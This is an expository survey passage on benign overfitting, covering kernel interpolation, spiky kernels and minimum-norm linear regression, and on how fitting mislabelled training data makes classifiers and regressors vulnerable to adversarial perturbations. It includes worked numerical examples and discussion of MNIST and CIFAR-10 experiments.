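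The proof covers every kernel width by treating wide and narrow kernels separately. The distance from one of $n$ random training inputs to its nearest neighbour is typically about $n^{-1/d}$. A wide kernel limits how sharply the function can bend, so fitting a noisy label also shifts the prediction throughout a surrounding ball whose radius is a fixed fraction of that distance. Each ball has a volume of order $1/n$, so $n$ of them fill a constant share of the input space. A narrow kernel avoids this problem, but the function then falls back towards zero between the training inputs and no longer follows $f^*$.

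According to Yang's *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025), Buchholz extended the result in 2022 to all fixed dimensions and to a wider family of kernels. The norms of these kernels measure a function's derivatives up to an order between $d/2$ and $3d/4$.

The failure doesn't require an exact fit. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) consider functions in the same family whose training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction and whose norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolant's. They show that the excess risk of any such function stays above a constant times $\sigma^2$, so stopping training slightly early or adding a very small penalty does not help. Haas and colleagues also prove inconsistency for the neural tangent kernel of fully connected ReLU networks, a result Mallinar and colleagues had derived from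 an approximate formula.

These theorems, like the results of Mallinar and colleagues, describe what happens as the amount of data grows to infinity while the dimension stays fixed. MNIST is finite, so the theorems do not contradict the kernel machines' low error on it.

### Adding narrow spikes to a kernel

Haas and colleagues show that a kernel machine can overfit benignly in a fixed dimension if its kernel includes a spike. They add a very narrow kernel of height $\rho$ to an ordinary smooth one:

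$$K(x,z)=K_{\text{smooth}}(x,z)+\rho\,K_{\text{spike}}(x,z).$$

If the spike is much narrower than the gaps between training inputs, it is 1 when the two inputs coincide and almost 0 for any two different training inputs. The matrix of similarities is then approximately $K_{\text{smooth}}+\rho I$, and the interpolation weights satisfy

$$K_{\text{smooth}}\,\alpha+\rho\,\alpha=y.$$

At a test input away from the training inputs, the spikes contribute almost nothing, so the prediction is $\sum_i\alpha_iK_{\text{smooth}}(x_i,x)$. This is exactly the prediction of kernel ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large norms and does not fit the noise. At training input $x_i$, the spike adds $\rho\alpha_i$, which makes up the difference between the smooth prediction and the label.

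In the earlier example of two inputs with similarity 0.9 and labels $+1$ and $-1$, a spike of height $\rho=0.5$ reduces the weights from $10$ and $-10$ to about $1.67$ and $-1.67$. At the first input, the smooth part then predicts 0.17 and the spike supplies the other 0.83. If one of the labels is wrong, it affects predictions elsewhere much less than it would without the spike.

The excess risk vanishes only if $\rho$ shrinks slowly and the spikes narrow quickly as the training set grows. The closest two of $n$ random inputs are typically about $n^{-2/d}$ apart, and the spikes must be narrower than that. For 1,000 inputs, this distance is about $10^{-6}$ in one dimension and 0.25 in ten, so high-dimensional data allow much wider spikes. With a suitable $\rho$, the interpolating function reaches the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors.

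A neural network can imitate these spikes through its activation function, the function that each hidden unit applies to its weighted input. The common ReLU activation is $\max(0,t)$. Haas and colleagues replace it with

$$\max(0,t)+\sqrt{\gamma}\,\sin\!\left(\sqrt{2/\gamma}\;t+\frac{\pi}{4}\right).$$

With the paper's value of $\gamma=1/5000$, the sine term is a ripple of height 0.014 that repeats every 0.063 units. During training, the ripples from many hidden units come to reinforce one another at the training inputs and cancel in between.

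They tested this with a two-layer network of 20,000 hidden units and 15 noisy training points on a circle. The ordinary ReLU network fitted the points but predicted poorly between them. With the ripple added to the activation, the network still fitted all the points, and its test error was close to the best possible. Removing the ripple from the trained network left only the smooth part of the function, which shows that the ripple was fitting the noise. The demonstration is small, and they leave open how to design such activations for larger networks and datasets. A later section covers how spikes affect adversarial risk.

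### Spreading the noise over many directions

High-dimensional data can produce a similar effect without any special kernel. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, analyse the linear predictor $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$ when the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the labels exactly. If the rows of the matrix $X$ are the training inputs, the one with the smallest norm is

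$$\hat\theta=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y.$$

The theorem depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the inputs along the matrix's perpendicular main directions. An error of $e$ in the weight along a direction with variance $\lambda$ adds $\lambda e^2$ to the standard risk. A badly wrong weight therefore adds little to the risk if the inputs hardly vary in its direction.

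Two effective ranks measure how many directions remain after the $k$ strongest:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the remaining $m$ directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal $m$. If a few of them dominate, both are much smaller. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant greater than 1. Under assumptions that include independent, light-tailed components along the main directions, the label noise adds

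$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the standard risk, up to constant factors. The term $k^*/n$ is the usual cost of estimating $k^*$ weights from $n$ noisy examples. The term $n/R_{k^*}$ is the cost of fitting the remaining noise with the weaker directions. If $k^*$ is at least a certain fraction of $n$, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times $\sigma^2$.

The predictor must also recover the true weights, which requires the total variance to be much smaller than $n$ times the largest variance. Overfitting is therefore benign if $r_0/n$, $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$ all go to zero. The data must have far more weak directions than training examples, but the combined variance of those directions must not be too large.

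### An example with ten strong directions

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. The inputs have ten directions with variance 1 and 100,000 with variance 0.001, and the true value depends only on the ten strong directions. The weak directions have a total variance of 100, so $r_0=110$, well below $n$, while $r_{10}=R_{10}=100{,}000$, which is 100 times $n$. For any $b$ up to 100, $k^*=10$ and the noise term is $0.01\sigma^2+0.01\sigma^2$, up to constants.

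The weak part of each training input has a squared length of about 100, while the inner product of the weak parts of two different inputs is typically about 0.3. Because the weak parts are nearly orthogonal, they add roughly $100I$ to the matrix $XX^\top$, just as narrow spikes add $\rho I$ to a kernel matrix. The minimum-norm interpolant therefore acts like ridge regression with a penalty of 100 in the ten strong directions.

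The penalty shrinks the weights on the ten strong directions to about $1000/1100=0.91$ of their size, which adds 0.8% of the variance of the true values to the risk. Noise in these weights adds about $0.008\sigma^2$. The weak directions fit what the strong ones leave over, including almost all of the label noise, and this adds another $0.010\sigma^2$. The predictor reproduces every noisy label, and the noise raises the risk by less than 2% of the noise variance.

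Changing the variance or the number of weak directions can easily upset this balance. If each weak direction had a variance of 0.01, the penalty would be 1,000, and the ten weights would shrink by half, losing a quarter of the variance of the true values. If there were only 2,000 weak directions, $n/R_{10}$ would be 0.5 and the noise would substantially increase the error.

Bartlett and colleagues find that such conditions are much harder to meet with infinitely many directions and a fixed covariance. If the variances $\lambda_k$ are proportional to $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$. But adding the same small variance to each of a large but finite number of directions makes overfitting benign even if the original variances fall off very quickly.

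The results do not transfer directly to neural networks. A very wide network is nearly linear in its weights, but the features it computes from an input do not have the independent components the theorem assumes.

### How an interpolating method can lose the signal or fit noise badly

Any method that fits noisy labels exactly has some excess error. In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) calculate the smallest possible excess error, which an ideal interpolating predictor chosen with knowledge of the true weights would achieve. Under mild conditions, this minimum goes to zero as the number of features grows. Extra features therefore make it possible to fit noise harmlessly, but a practical method may still do much worse.

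The minimum-norm predictor can fail because it spreads the signal as well as the noise, which Muthukumar and colleagues call signal "bleeding". Suppose all 100,000 directions have variance 1 and there are 1,000 examples. Fitting the noise adds only about 1% of its variance to the risk. But the predictor keeps, on average, only 1% of the squared length of the true weight vector, so it misses almost all of the signal. In the earlier example, the ten strong directions prevented this.

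Methods that use as few features as possible, such as minimizing the sum of the absolute weights, can recover a signal that depends on only a few features. But when they also have to fit the noise exactly, they concentrate it in a small number of weights, where it does more harm. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore use such a method to recover the signal, and a second step to spread the remaining noise across many weights. For signals that depend on few features, this combination achieves the best possible rate among interpolating methods.

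Whether overfitting is benign also depends on the distribution of the inputs. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that, when a method minimizes a norm other than the $\ell_2$ norm, overfitting can be benign for Gaussian data but not for other data, or the reverse.

### Averages and individual inputs

All of these results bound an average over test inputs. Simplicial interpolation still returns the wrong class at a mislabeled corner and throughout the small simplex around it. In linear regression, the standard risk multiplies the squared weight error in each direction by the variance of the inputs in that direction, but an attacker can move an input in any direction, however little the data vary along it.

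The prediction at a given input may never settle, even if the average error is small. For the 1998 method with $a=d$, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra report that at any fixed input, the regression estimate almost surely does not converge, even if the true function is constant. As training data accumulate, new points with noisy labels keep arriving close to that input and disturbing its prediction, although the share of inputs with a large error shrinks to zero.

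Measures only slightly stricter than the average squared error can detect the spikes. Yang proves that, for many standard kernels in a fixed dimension, the interpolating function does not converge to $f^*$ in any norm that also gives some weight to how sharply the error fluctuates. Confining the noise or spreading it out therefore does not limit the error at the worst point near an input. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra use the same wrong labels to prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable.

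## Why fitted wrong labels leave an error near every input

A classifier that fits its training data exactly makes errors in a region around each mislabelled training input. As the training set grows, these regions can shrink fast enough to keep the average error low, but the number of mislabelled inputs keeps rising. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra prove that mislabelled inputs eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible test input.

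### The covering argument

Their theorem is about classification with two classes. The inputs lie in a closed and bounded region $\Omega$ with a probability density that is positive throughout it, and every input has some chance of receiving a wrong label. Let $f_n$ be a classifier that interpolates $n$ random training examples, let $f^*$ be the Bayes classifier, and let

$$A_n=\{x\in\Omega:\ f_n(x)\neq f^*(x)\}$$

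be the set of inputs on which the two disagree. If the classifier is consistent, the probability of $A_n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem states that for any distance $\epsilon>0$ and any $\delta>0$, once $n$ is large enough, every point of $\Omega$ lies within $2\epsilon$ of $A_n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

To prove this, cover $\Omega$ with balls of radius $\epsilon$ centred in $\Omega$. A finite number $M$ of them is enough, because $\Omega$ is closed and bounded. Each ball has a positive probability of receiving a given training example with a wrong label. Let $q$ be the smallest of these $M$ probabilities. The chance that a particular ball receives no wrong label from $n$ examples is at most $(1-q)^n\le e^{-qn}$, so the chance that at least one ball receives none is at most $Me^{-qn}$. This is no more than $\delta$ once

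$$n\ge\frac1q\ln\frac M\delta.$$

Every ball then contains a mislabelled training input. Any point $x$ of $\Omega$ lies in the same ball as such an input $z$. Both are within $\epsilon$ of the centre, so they are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. Since $f_n$ interpolates, it returns the wrong label at $z$, so $z$ is in $A_n$.

The proof uses interpolation but not consistency, so every interpolating classifier has errors this close to every input. If the classifier is also consistent, the errors are rare. The local averages with infinite weights at the training inputs are both interpolating and consistent.

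An error at $z$ is useful to an attacker only if the label predicted at $z$ is also wrong for $x$, which it may not be if the correct class changes between the two points. But if $x$ is not on the Bayes classifier's decision boundary, all points close enough to $x$ have the same correct class as $x$, so a wrong label on any of them is also wrong for $x$.

### Ten thousand points in a square

Suppose 10,000 training inputs fall uniformly at random in a square with sides of length 1. Blue is the correct class everywhere, and 5% of the labels are wrong. The classifier errs within 0.002 of each of the 500 mislabelled inputs and nowhere else. Each error region has an area of $\pi\times0.002^2\approx0.0000126$, so the 500 regions cover about 0.6% of the square, and the classifier misclassifies about 0.6% of random test inputs.

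An attacker with a perturbation radius of 0.05 succeeds whenever a mislabelled input lies within 0.05 of the test input. A disc of that radius has an area of 0.00785 and contains 3.9 mislabelled inputs on average. The chance that it contains none is about $e^{-3.9}$, or 2%, so the attacker succeeds on about 98% of test inputs. The success rate is slightly lower near the edges of the square, where part of the disc lies outside. A random shift within the same disc causes an error only about 0.6% of the time.

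With 1,000,000 training inputs, the attacker needs a perturbation radius of only 0.005 for the same success rate. There are now 50,000 error regions, which still cover 0.6% of the square if each has a radius of 0.0002. If the regions shrink faster than this as training inputs are added, the average error falls even though the attacker needs smaller and smaller perturbations. Peng and Yang find a similar effect in regression, where more training data can make interpolating methods less robust. They call it the "curse of sample size".

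In a ten-dimensional cube, a ball of radius 0.05 has a volume of about $2.5\times10^{-13}$, so the same calculation gives about $10^{-10}$ expected mislabelled inputs within that distance of a test input. Raising that number to 3.9 would take about $3\times10^{14}$ training examples. To reach 3.9 with 10,000 examples, the attacker would need a radius of at least 0.56, more than half the side of the cube.

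The main objection to explaining real adversarial examples by the covering argument is that it may require too many training examples. The number of balls grows exponentially with the dimension, and the number of examples needed to put a wrong label in each ball can grow just as fast. The theorem is true in every dimension, but a dataset of images with thousands of dimensions may be far too small for the theorem to matter.

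### Data that gather in clusters

Real inputs do not fill a cube evenly, so a covering need only include the places where data are common. Sanyal and colleagues use this to prove a theorem for a finite number of examples. Suppose that $k$ balls of radius $r/2$ together contain at least a share $c_1$ of the data, that each ball contains at least $c_2/k$, and that all inputs in a ball have the same correct class. Each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. If

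$$n\ge\frac{k}{\eta c_2}\ln\frac k\delta,$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, any classifier that fits every training label has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ at perturbation radius $r$. The proof is the covering argument applied to these $k$ balls.

If the data form 100 equally common clusters and 5% of labels are wrong, about 18,400 examples are enough to make every input vulnerable with 99% probability, whatever the dimension. But the attacker must be able to move an input by the full width of a cluster, which for photographs may be far more than an invisible change.

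The requirement that each ball contain only one class is also doubtful for images. Paleka and Sanyal found that CIFAR-10 images in the same class are about as far apart as images in different classes, which suggests that balls large enough to hold many images would often mix classes.

### Experiments with added label noise

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the effect on a task built from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding fresh Gaussian noise to one image or the other, flipped some of the labels, and trained a four-layer network. They then attacked the network with 400 steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 64/255.

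Sanyal and colleagues changed the variance of the Gaussian noise to control how easily the network could fit wrong labels. At a variance of 0.1, examples of the same digit were so similar that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both its test error and its adversarial error stayed low. At 0.3, the network began to fit wrong labels only when there were enough of them, and from that point adversarial error increased rapidly while test error remained very low. At 0.5, the network fitted every label, and test error rose, but adversarial error rose further.

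Wrong labels were present at all three variances, but they caused vulnerability only when the network fitted them. This supports the theory, although changing the variance also changed the task. Two other observations also support it. In the network's last hidden layer, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples whose given label matched the attacker's wrong answer. Far fewer attacks succeeded after 20 training steps, when the network had learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones, than after 160 steps, when it had fitted all the wrong labels.

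The researchers then redrew a share of the labels at random in the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST, and ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10. For all four networks, the error under PGD rose sharply with the share of random labels, while the error on clean test images rose much more slowly.

Paleka and Sanyal report that, for DenseNet121 trained with 10% random labels, adversarial error reached roughly 80% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of about 0.004, which is about one brightness step in an 8-bit image. With 70% random labels, a radius of about 0.001 was enough. Some of this error has causes other than attacks that exploit fitted wrong labels. At the higher rate, about 63% of the training labels are wrong, so the network also makes many errors without an attack, and networks trained on clean labels are vulnerable too. The increase in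 adversarial error with label noise is therefore better evidence for the effect of fitted wrong labels than the amount of error at either noise rate.

### Wrong labels that adversarial training leaves unfitted

Standard datasets contain wrong labels even when no one has added any. Sanyal and colleagues found several in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by inspecting the training images that adversarially trained networks misclassified. Ordinary networks had fitted these wrong labels, but networks trained with standard adversarial training or a variant called TRADES had not.

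This search could not find wrong labels that the robust networks had fitted, so it does not show how many they leave unfitted. In a controlled test that gives a better estimate, the researchers assigned random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary convolutional network fitted all the labels, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had wrong labels.

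Almost all the training examples that the network failed to fit therefore had wrong labels, but it fitted most of the wrong labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 received random labels, and about 8,100 of those were wrong. The 994 that the network did not fit are only about 12% of the wrong labels. Adversarial training made the network somewhat less likely to fit noise, but it still fitted about 7,100 wrong labels.

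Adversarial training can also prevent a network from fitting correct labels on unusual images. On the original CIFAR-10 labels, training accuracy was 99.98% with ordinary training, 97.23% with adversarial training at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25, and 86.03% at a radius of 1. The corresponding test accuracies were 95.25%, 92.77% and 81.62%.

Sanyal and colleagues used a memorization score to check which training images the robust network failed to fit. The score measures how much more often a model gives an image its training label when that image is in the training set than when it is left out. The training images that only the robust network misclassified had above-average scores. Many resembled a test image that the robust network also got wrong, so failing to fit rare training images probably explains part of the fall in test accuracy.

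Sanyal and colleagues also construct a case in which a classifier can leave wrong labels unfitted without losing accuracy. The inputs lie in short intervals around certain whole numbers, and the correct class depends on the binary digits of the nearest whole number. Classifiers in one family must give every input in an interval the same class. They cannot fit isolated wrong labels, so with enough data the best of them predicts the majority label in each interval. It makes no test errors, even when inputs are shifted by any amount less than 1/4.

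A second family contains classifiers that can give individual points their own class. Such a classifier can fit every wrong label and still have zero test error, because single points have probability zero. But for any perturbation radius, with enough data, every classifier in the family that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least 10%.

### A bound for any data distribution

Paleka and Sanyal remove the assumption that each ball contains only one class. Choose any closed and bounded set $C$ of inputs. Let $\mu(C)$ be the probability that an input falls in it, and let $N$ be the smallest number of balls of radius $r/2$ that cover it. If

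$$n\ge\frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least $\mu(C)/4$ at radius $r$.

The factor of 1/4 comes from halving the probability twice. The proof first restricts $C$ to the inputs in its more common class, which have at least half of its probability. A wrong label on one of these inputs is then also wrong for all the others. Next, the proof discards every ball that contains less than $1/(2N)$ of the remaining probability. There are at most $N$ such balls, so discarding them loses less than half. Each remaining ball is likely enough to receive training examples that, by the covering argument, every remaining ball contains an example with a wrong label.

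These constants are conservative. With an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.05, 400 small squares cover the unit square. The theorem requires about 720,000 examples to guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 25% with 99% probability, while the direct calculation gave a risk of about 98% with only 10,000 examples.

Choosing a better $C$ can reduce the number of examples required far more than improving the constants would. Suppose that 80% of the data are uniform over a cube of any dimension and the other 20% fall in a small corner cube with side length $r$. The number of balls needed to cover the large cube grows exponentially with the dimension, but a single $\ell_\infty$ ball covers the corner. With 5% wrong labels, about 4,200 examples guarantee that at least 5% of inputs are vulnerable. The bound therefore depends on how concentrated the data are, and a few dense regions can make some inputs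 vulnerable with far fewer examples than the rest would need.

### Where the bound falls short of the experiments

Covering the whole cube of possible MNIST images takes $5^{784}$ (about $10^{548}$) $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 0.2. Paleka and Sanyal estimate, more roughly, that the training set would need $10^{784}$ images. In the experiments, the effect was strong with about 50,000 images.

Real images may lie near a surface of much lower dimension $k$, for which the covering number grows only like $(1/r)^k$. Paleka and Sanyal used the DenseNet121 measurements to test whether this slower growth could close the gap. If the bound described the experiment, $\eta r^k$ would be the same whenever the training set and the adversarial error were the same. Raising the noise $\eta$ from 10% to 70% reduced the radius $r$ needed for 80% adversarial error by a factor of four, so $4^k\approx7$ and $k\approx1.4$.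 That is too low for photographs of animals and vehicles, which vary in far more than two ways. The estimate is crude because it attributes the whole 80% error to wrong labels, but it does not support the idea that a low-dimensional covering explains the result.

A sharper theorem of the same generality cannot explain it either. Paleka and Sanyal consider inputs uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, with the correct class depending on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. They draw $1.01^d$ training examples with any amount of label noise below 100%. A classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled training points fits all of these labels, yet its adversarial risk for attacks of $\ell_2$ length below 1/4 goes to zero as $d$ grows.

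Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they are typically about 1.4 apart. A test input is so unlikely to fall within 1/4 of a given training point that most inputs are farther than that from every training point, even with $1.01^d$ training points in dimension $d$. For CIFAR-10 images, $1.01^d$ is about $2\times10^{13}$.

Fitting wrong labels exactly therefore does not force a classifier to be vulnerable at realistic sample sizes in high dimensions. An explanation of the experiments must also involve some other property of the images or the networks. The classifier in this construction is very artificial, since its errors are single points, and the result does not show how to train a network that behaves like it.

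### Random, malicious and human label errors

Paleka and Sanyal compare random label noise with a poisoner, who should do more damage by choosing where to place a share $\eta$ of the training examples and giving them wrong labels. They measure the share of test inputs that have a wrong label within the perturbation radius. Random noise makes at least half as many inputs vulnerable as the poisoner does, given double the radius and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor.

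For example, suppose 500 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000 make 80% of inputs vulnerable at radius $r$. Then about 270,000 examples with 5% random noise make at least 40% vulnerable at radius $2r$, with 99% probability. The extra data are necessary because the random errors must hit most of the places the poisoner would have picked. Doubling the radius is a large concession in high dimensions, since even in ten dimensions it multiplies the volume within the attacker's reach by about a thousand.

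Human labelling errors appear to harm adversarial robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks to interpolate versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each image labelled by majority vote among three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. They also trained the same architecture on the original labels and on labels with uniform noise at the same rates. Under PGD attacks, uniform noise led to higher adversarial error than human errors on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

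Uniform label noise is the easiest kind to tolerate for ordinary test accuracy, but here it did more harm than human labeling mistakes. Paleka and Sanyal attribute this to people making most of their mistakes on unusual images. A mislabeled image of a rare kind has few other images near it, so an attacker has few opportunities to exploit it.

The share of inputs that an attacker can push to a wrong label depends on where the wrong labels fall. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, half of them in 10 common intervals and half in 100,000 rare ones. Each interval has length 0.5, and the gaps between them are too wide for the attacker to cross. Of 10,000 training examples, 500 have wrong labels. If these errors are spread uniformly over the examples, about 250 fall in the common intervals, roughly 25 in each. An attacker with radius 0.05 can then reach a wrong label from nearly every input in those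 intervals, which is almost half of all inputs. If all 500 errors fall in rare intervals instead, they expose at most 500 of those intervals, which hold 0.25% of all inputs.

Paleka and Sanyal compared memorization scores in CIFAR-10 to check whether real labelling errors follow this pattern. The images that people mislabelled had higher average scores than their classes as a whole, which fits the explanation. But a high score alone isn't enough to tell whether an image is unusual or mislabelled, because other training images help little in predicting the label in either case. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* that current research often confuses the two. The difference matters because fitting unusual but correctly labelled images improves accuracy on similar test images, while fitting wrong labels doesn't.

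### The size of a network's error regions

The dimension problem is less severe for trained networks because their errors are not confined to isolated points. If fitting a wrong label changes a network's output over a wide region, an attacker can reach that region from much further away. Paleka and Sanyal attribute such behaviour to inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to produce some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

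Larger error regions give an attacker only limited help if they are round. In the ten-dimensional cube with 500 mislabelled inputs, if each error region were a ball of radius 0.29, the regions would together cover only about 0.6% of the cube, ignoring its edges. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.05 could reach them from any point within 0.34 of a mislabelled input, or about 3% of the cube. That is far more than the $10^{-10}$ of the earlier calculation, but far less than the 98% in the square. For a given volume, a ball is the shape that an attacker can reach from the fewest points, so any other shape would expose more inputs.

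Paleka and Sanyal construct an example in which the error regions have the kind of shape most favourable to an attacker. All inputs lie on a horizontal line in the plane, but the attacker may also move them vertically. The error region around each mislabelled point is shaped like a T. Its stem meets the line only at the mislabelled point, and its wide bar lies just above the line. Random test inputs stay on the line, so they never land in the bar. The attacker can push any input beneath the bar up into it and change the input's predicted label.

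Suppose the line is 100 units long, the perturbation radius is 0.1, and there are three such mislabelled points. If the errors were isolated points, the attacker could exploit 0.6% of the line. If each bar extends 5 units to either side, the attacker can exploit up to 30%. The ordinary test error is zero in both cases.

The example shows that the shape of the error regions can matter more than their number, but it assumes the width of the bars and does not show that training a network produces wide ones. Paleka and Sanyal state that the adversarial risk stays above a constant for this family of classifiers. Their proof gives a lower bound proportional to the width, so the result holds only if the width is a fixed fraction of the line.

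Their evidence that networks behave this way comes from a very small experiment. They drew 50 points in three dimensions, with the third coordinate varying far less than the other two. The correct class depended only on the first coordinate. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units until it fitted all the labels, including the flipped ones.

They then plotted the network's answers on the plane where the third coordinate is zero and on parallel planes 0.04 above and below it. On each outer plane, the network gave almost every point the same class. An attacker could therefore change the label of almost any input by changing its third coordinate by 0.04. Balls of the same radius around the mislabelled points covered a much smaller part of the central plane. The pattern appeared in all three repetitions, each with a new sample.

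A plausible reason is that the network had to use tiny differences in the third coordinate to separate mislabelled points from their correctly labelled neighbours, which made its output very sensitive to that coordinate everywhere. Natural images also vary little in many directions, so the same thing could happen in a large image network, but an experiment with fifty points in three dimensions cannot establish that it does.

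The reply thus shows how wrong labels could make most inputs vulnerable without exponentially many examples. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others, because they measured how often attacks succeed, not the shape of the regions the attacks reach. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer and a suitable data distribution, the number of examples needed to guarantee vulnerability grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of hidden units.

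## What exact fitting costs under attack in low-dimensional regression

In regression, a noisy label can be wrong by any amount, and an attacker who can move an input to a fitted training point does more damage the larger the error in that point's label. Peng and Yang calculate, up to constant factors, how much fitting noisy labels adds to the adversarial risk. Their result applies to every method that fits its training labels closely, regardless of the kernel, network or training algorithm.

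### Estimators that fit every label to within δ

The inputs fill the cube $[0,1]^d$, with a probability density that stays between two positive constants. Each label is $Y_i=f^*(X_i)+\xi_i$, where the errors $\xi_i$ are independent and Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. An estimator is a rule that turns a training set into a function $\hat f$. It belongs to the class $\mathcal I(\delta)$ if

$$\max_{1\le i\le n}|\hat f(X_i)-Y_i|\le\delta.$$

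Every estimator in the class fits each label to within $\delta$. At $\delta=0$ the estimators interpolate the data, and larger values allow a looser fit.

The true function is bounded and has smoothness $\beta$. For $\beta\le1$, this is the earlier limit of $L\|x-z\|_2^\beta$ on its change between inputs $x$ and $z$. For $\beta>1$, its slope is bounded as well, and larger values of $\beta$ impose similar limits on higher derivatives. The minimax adversarial risk of the class is

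$$\inf_{\hat f\in\mathcal I(\delta)}\ \sup_{f^*}\ R_r(\hat f),$$

where $R_r$ is the adversarial risk at perturbation radius $r$, averaged over training sets. This is the risk of the best estimator in the class on the true function that it handles worst.

### The best rate without the fitting requirement

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, prove that the minimax adversarial risk over all estimators, with no requirement to fit the labels, is of order

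$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The second term is the usual rate for the standard risk. The first arises because the true function can change by up to about $r^{\min(1,\beta)}$ within the attacker's reach, so even a perfect estimator has this error. Attacks worsen the rate only when $r$ exceeds $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ for $\beta\le1$, or $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for $\beta>1$.

To reach this rate, the estimator divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial in each cell to the labels near the cell's centre. The usual cell width of about $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ is enough unless $r$ is larger, in which case the width has to grow in proportion to $r$ so that each prediction averages labels over a region as wide as the attacker's reach.

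As with the classifiers whose errors are single points, a low standard risk does not guarantee a low adversarial risk. If an estimator on the interval from 0 to 1 is wrong only at about $e^n$ evenly spaced points, an attacker with a radius of $e^{-n}$ can always reach one.

Interpolating estimators can have the same weakness. In *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression*, Chhor, Sigalla and Tsybakov (2022) replace the local averages with local polynomials, keeping the infinite weights at the training inputs. They prove that this method interpolates with high probability and reaches the optimal standard rate for every $\beta>0$.

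### The cost of fitting noisy labels

Under attack, Peng and Yang show that the minimax risk for $\mathcal I(\delta)$ has an additional term:

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}+\int_{[0,1]^d}\mathbb E\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx.$$

Here $(a)_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and zero otherwise. For each test input $x$, the new term takes the largest label error within the attacker's reach, subtracts the tolerance $\delta$, and squares the result. If no training input is within reach, $x$ contributes zero.

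To see why no estimator in the class can avoid this term, suppose that $f^*=0$. Every label is then pure noise, $Y_i=\xi_i$. An estimator in $\mathcal I(\delta)$ must be within $\delta$ of $\xi_i$ at $X_i$, so $|\hat f(X_i)|\ge(|\xi_i|-\delta)_+$. An attacker who starts at $x$ can move to any training input within $r$, and the correct answer at $x$ is zero. Hence

$$\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\hat f(x')^2\ \ge\ \max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2.$$

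Averaging over training sets and test inputs gives the additional term, up to a constant that depends on the density. The argument holds whatever values the estimator takes between training inputs, so a better architecture or kernel cannot remove the term.

A construction shows that the bound cannot be raised by more than a constant factor. It takes an estimator that is robust to attacks and changes its value only at the training inputs, just enough to bring it within $\delta$ of each label. Peng and Yang prove that this function achieves the minimax rate for the class, and that continuous versions with narrow enough spikes do too. The additional term therefore describes the extra error under attack for the best interpolating estimators, and ordinary ones can do worse.

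### Loose, moderate and close fitting

The additional term depends on $\delta$ and on $nr^d$, which is proportional to the expected number of training inputs the attacker can reach.

If $\delta$ is at least a suitable constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, the additional term is no larger than the standard rate, so fitting the labels does not worsen the rate. But fitting them to within such a large $\delta$ is a very weak requirement. The largest of $n$ Gaussian errors is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, or $4.3\sigma$ for 10,000 labels. With a tolerance that large, the true function would usually count as fitting the data, although it fits none of the noise.

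A slightly tighter fit already has a cost. Suppose $\delta$ is at least a positive constant but at most $C(\log n)^t$ for some $t<1/2$. The additional term is then at least of order

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{C^2(\log n)^{2t}}{2\sigma^2}\right)\min(nr^d,1).$$

The exponential factor shrinks more slowly than any power of $n$, so the adversarial risk of such an estimator cannot fall as fast as any power of $n$ once $r$ reaches $n^{-1/d}$. A tolerance of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ is therefore almost necessary for the optimal rate at these radii.

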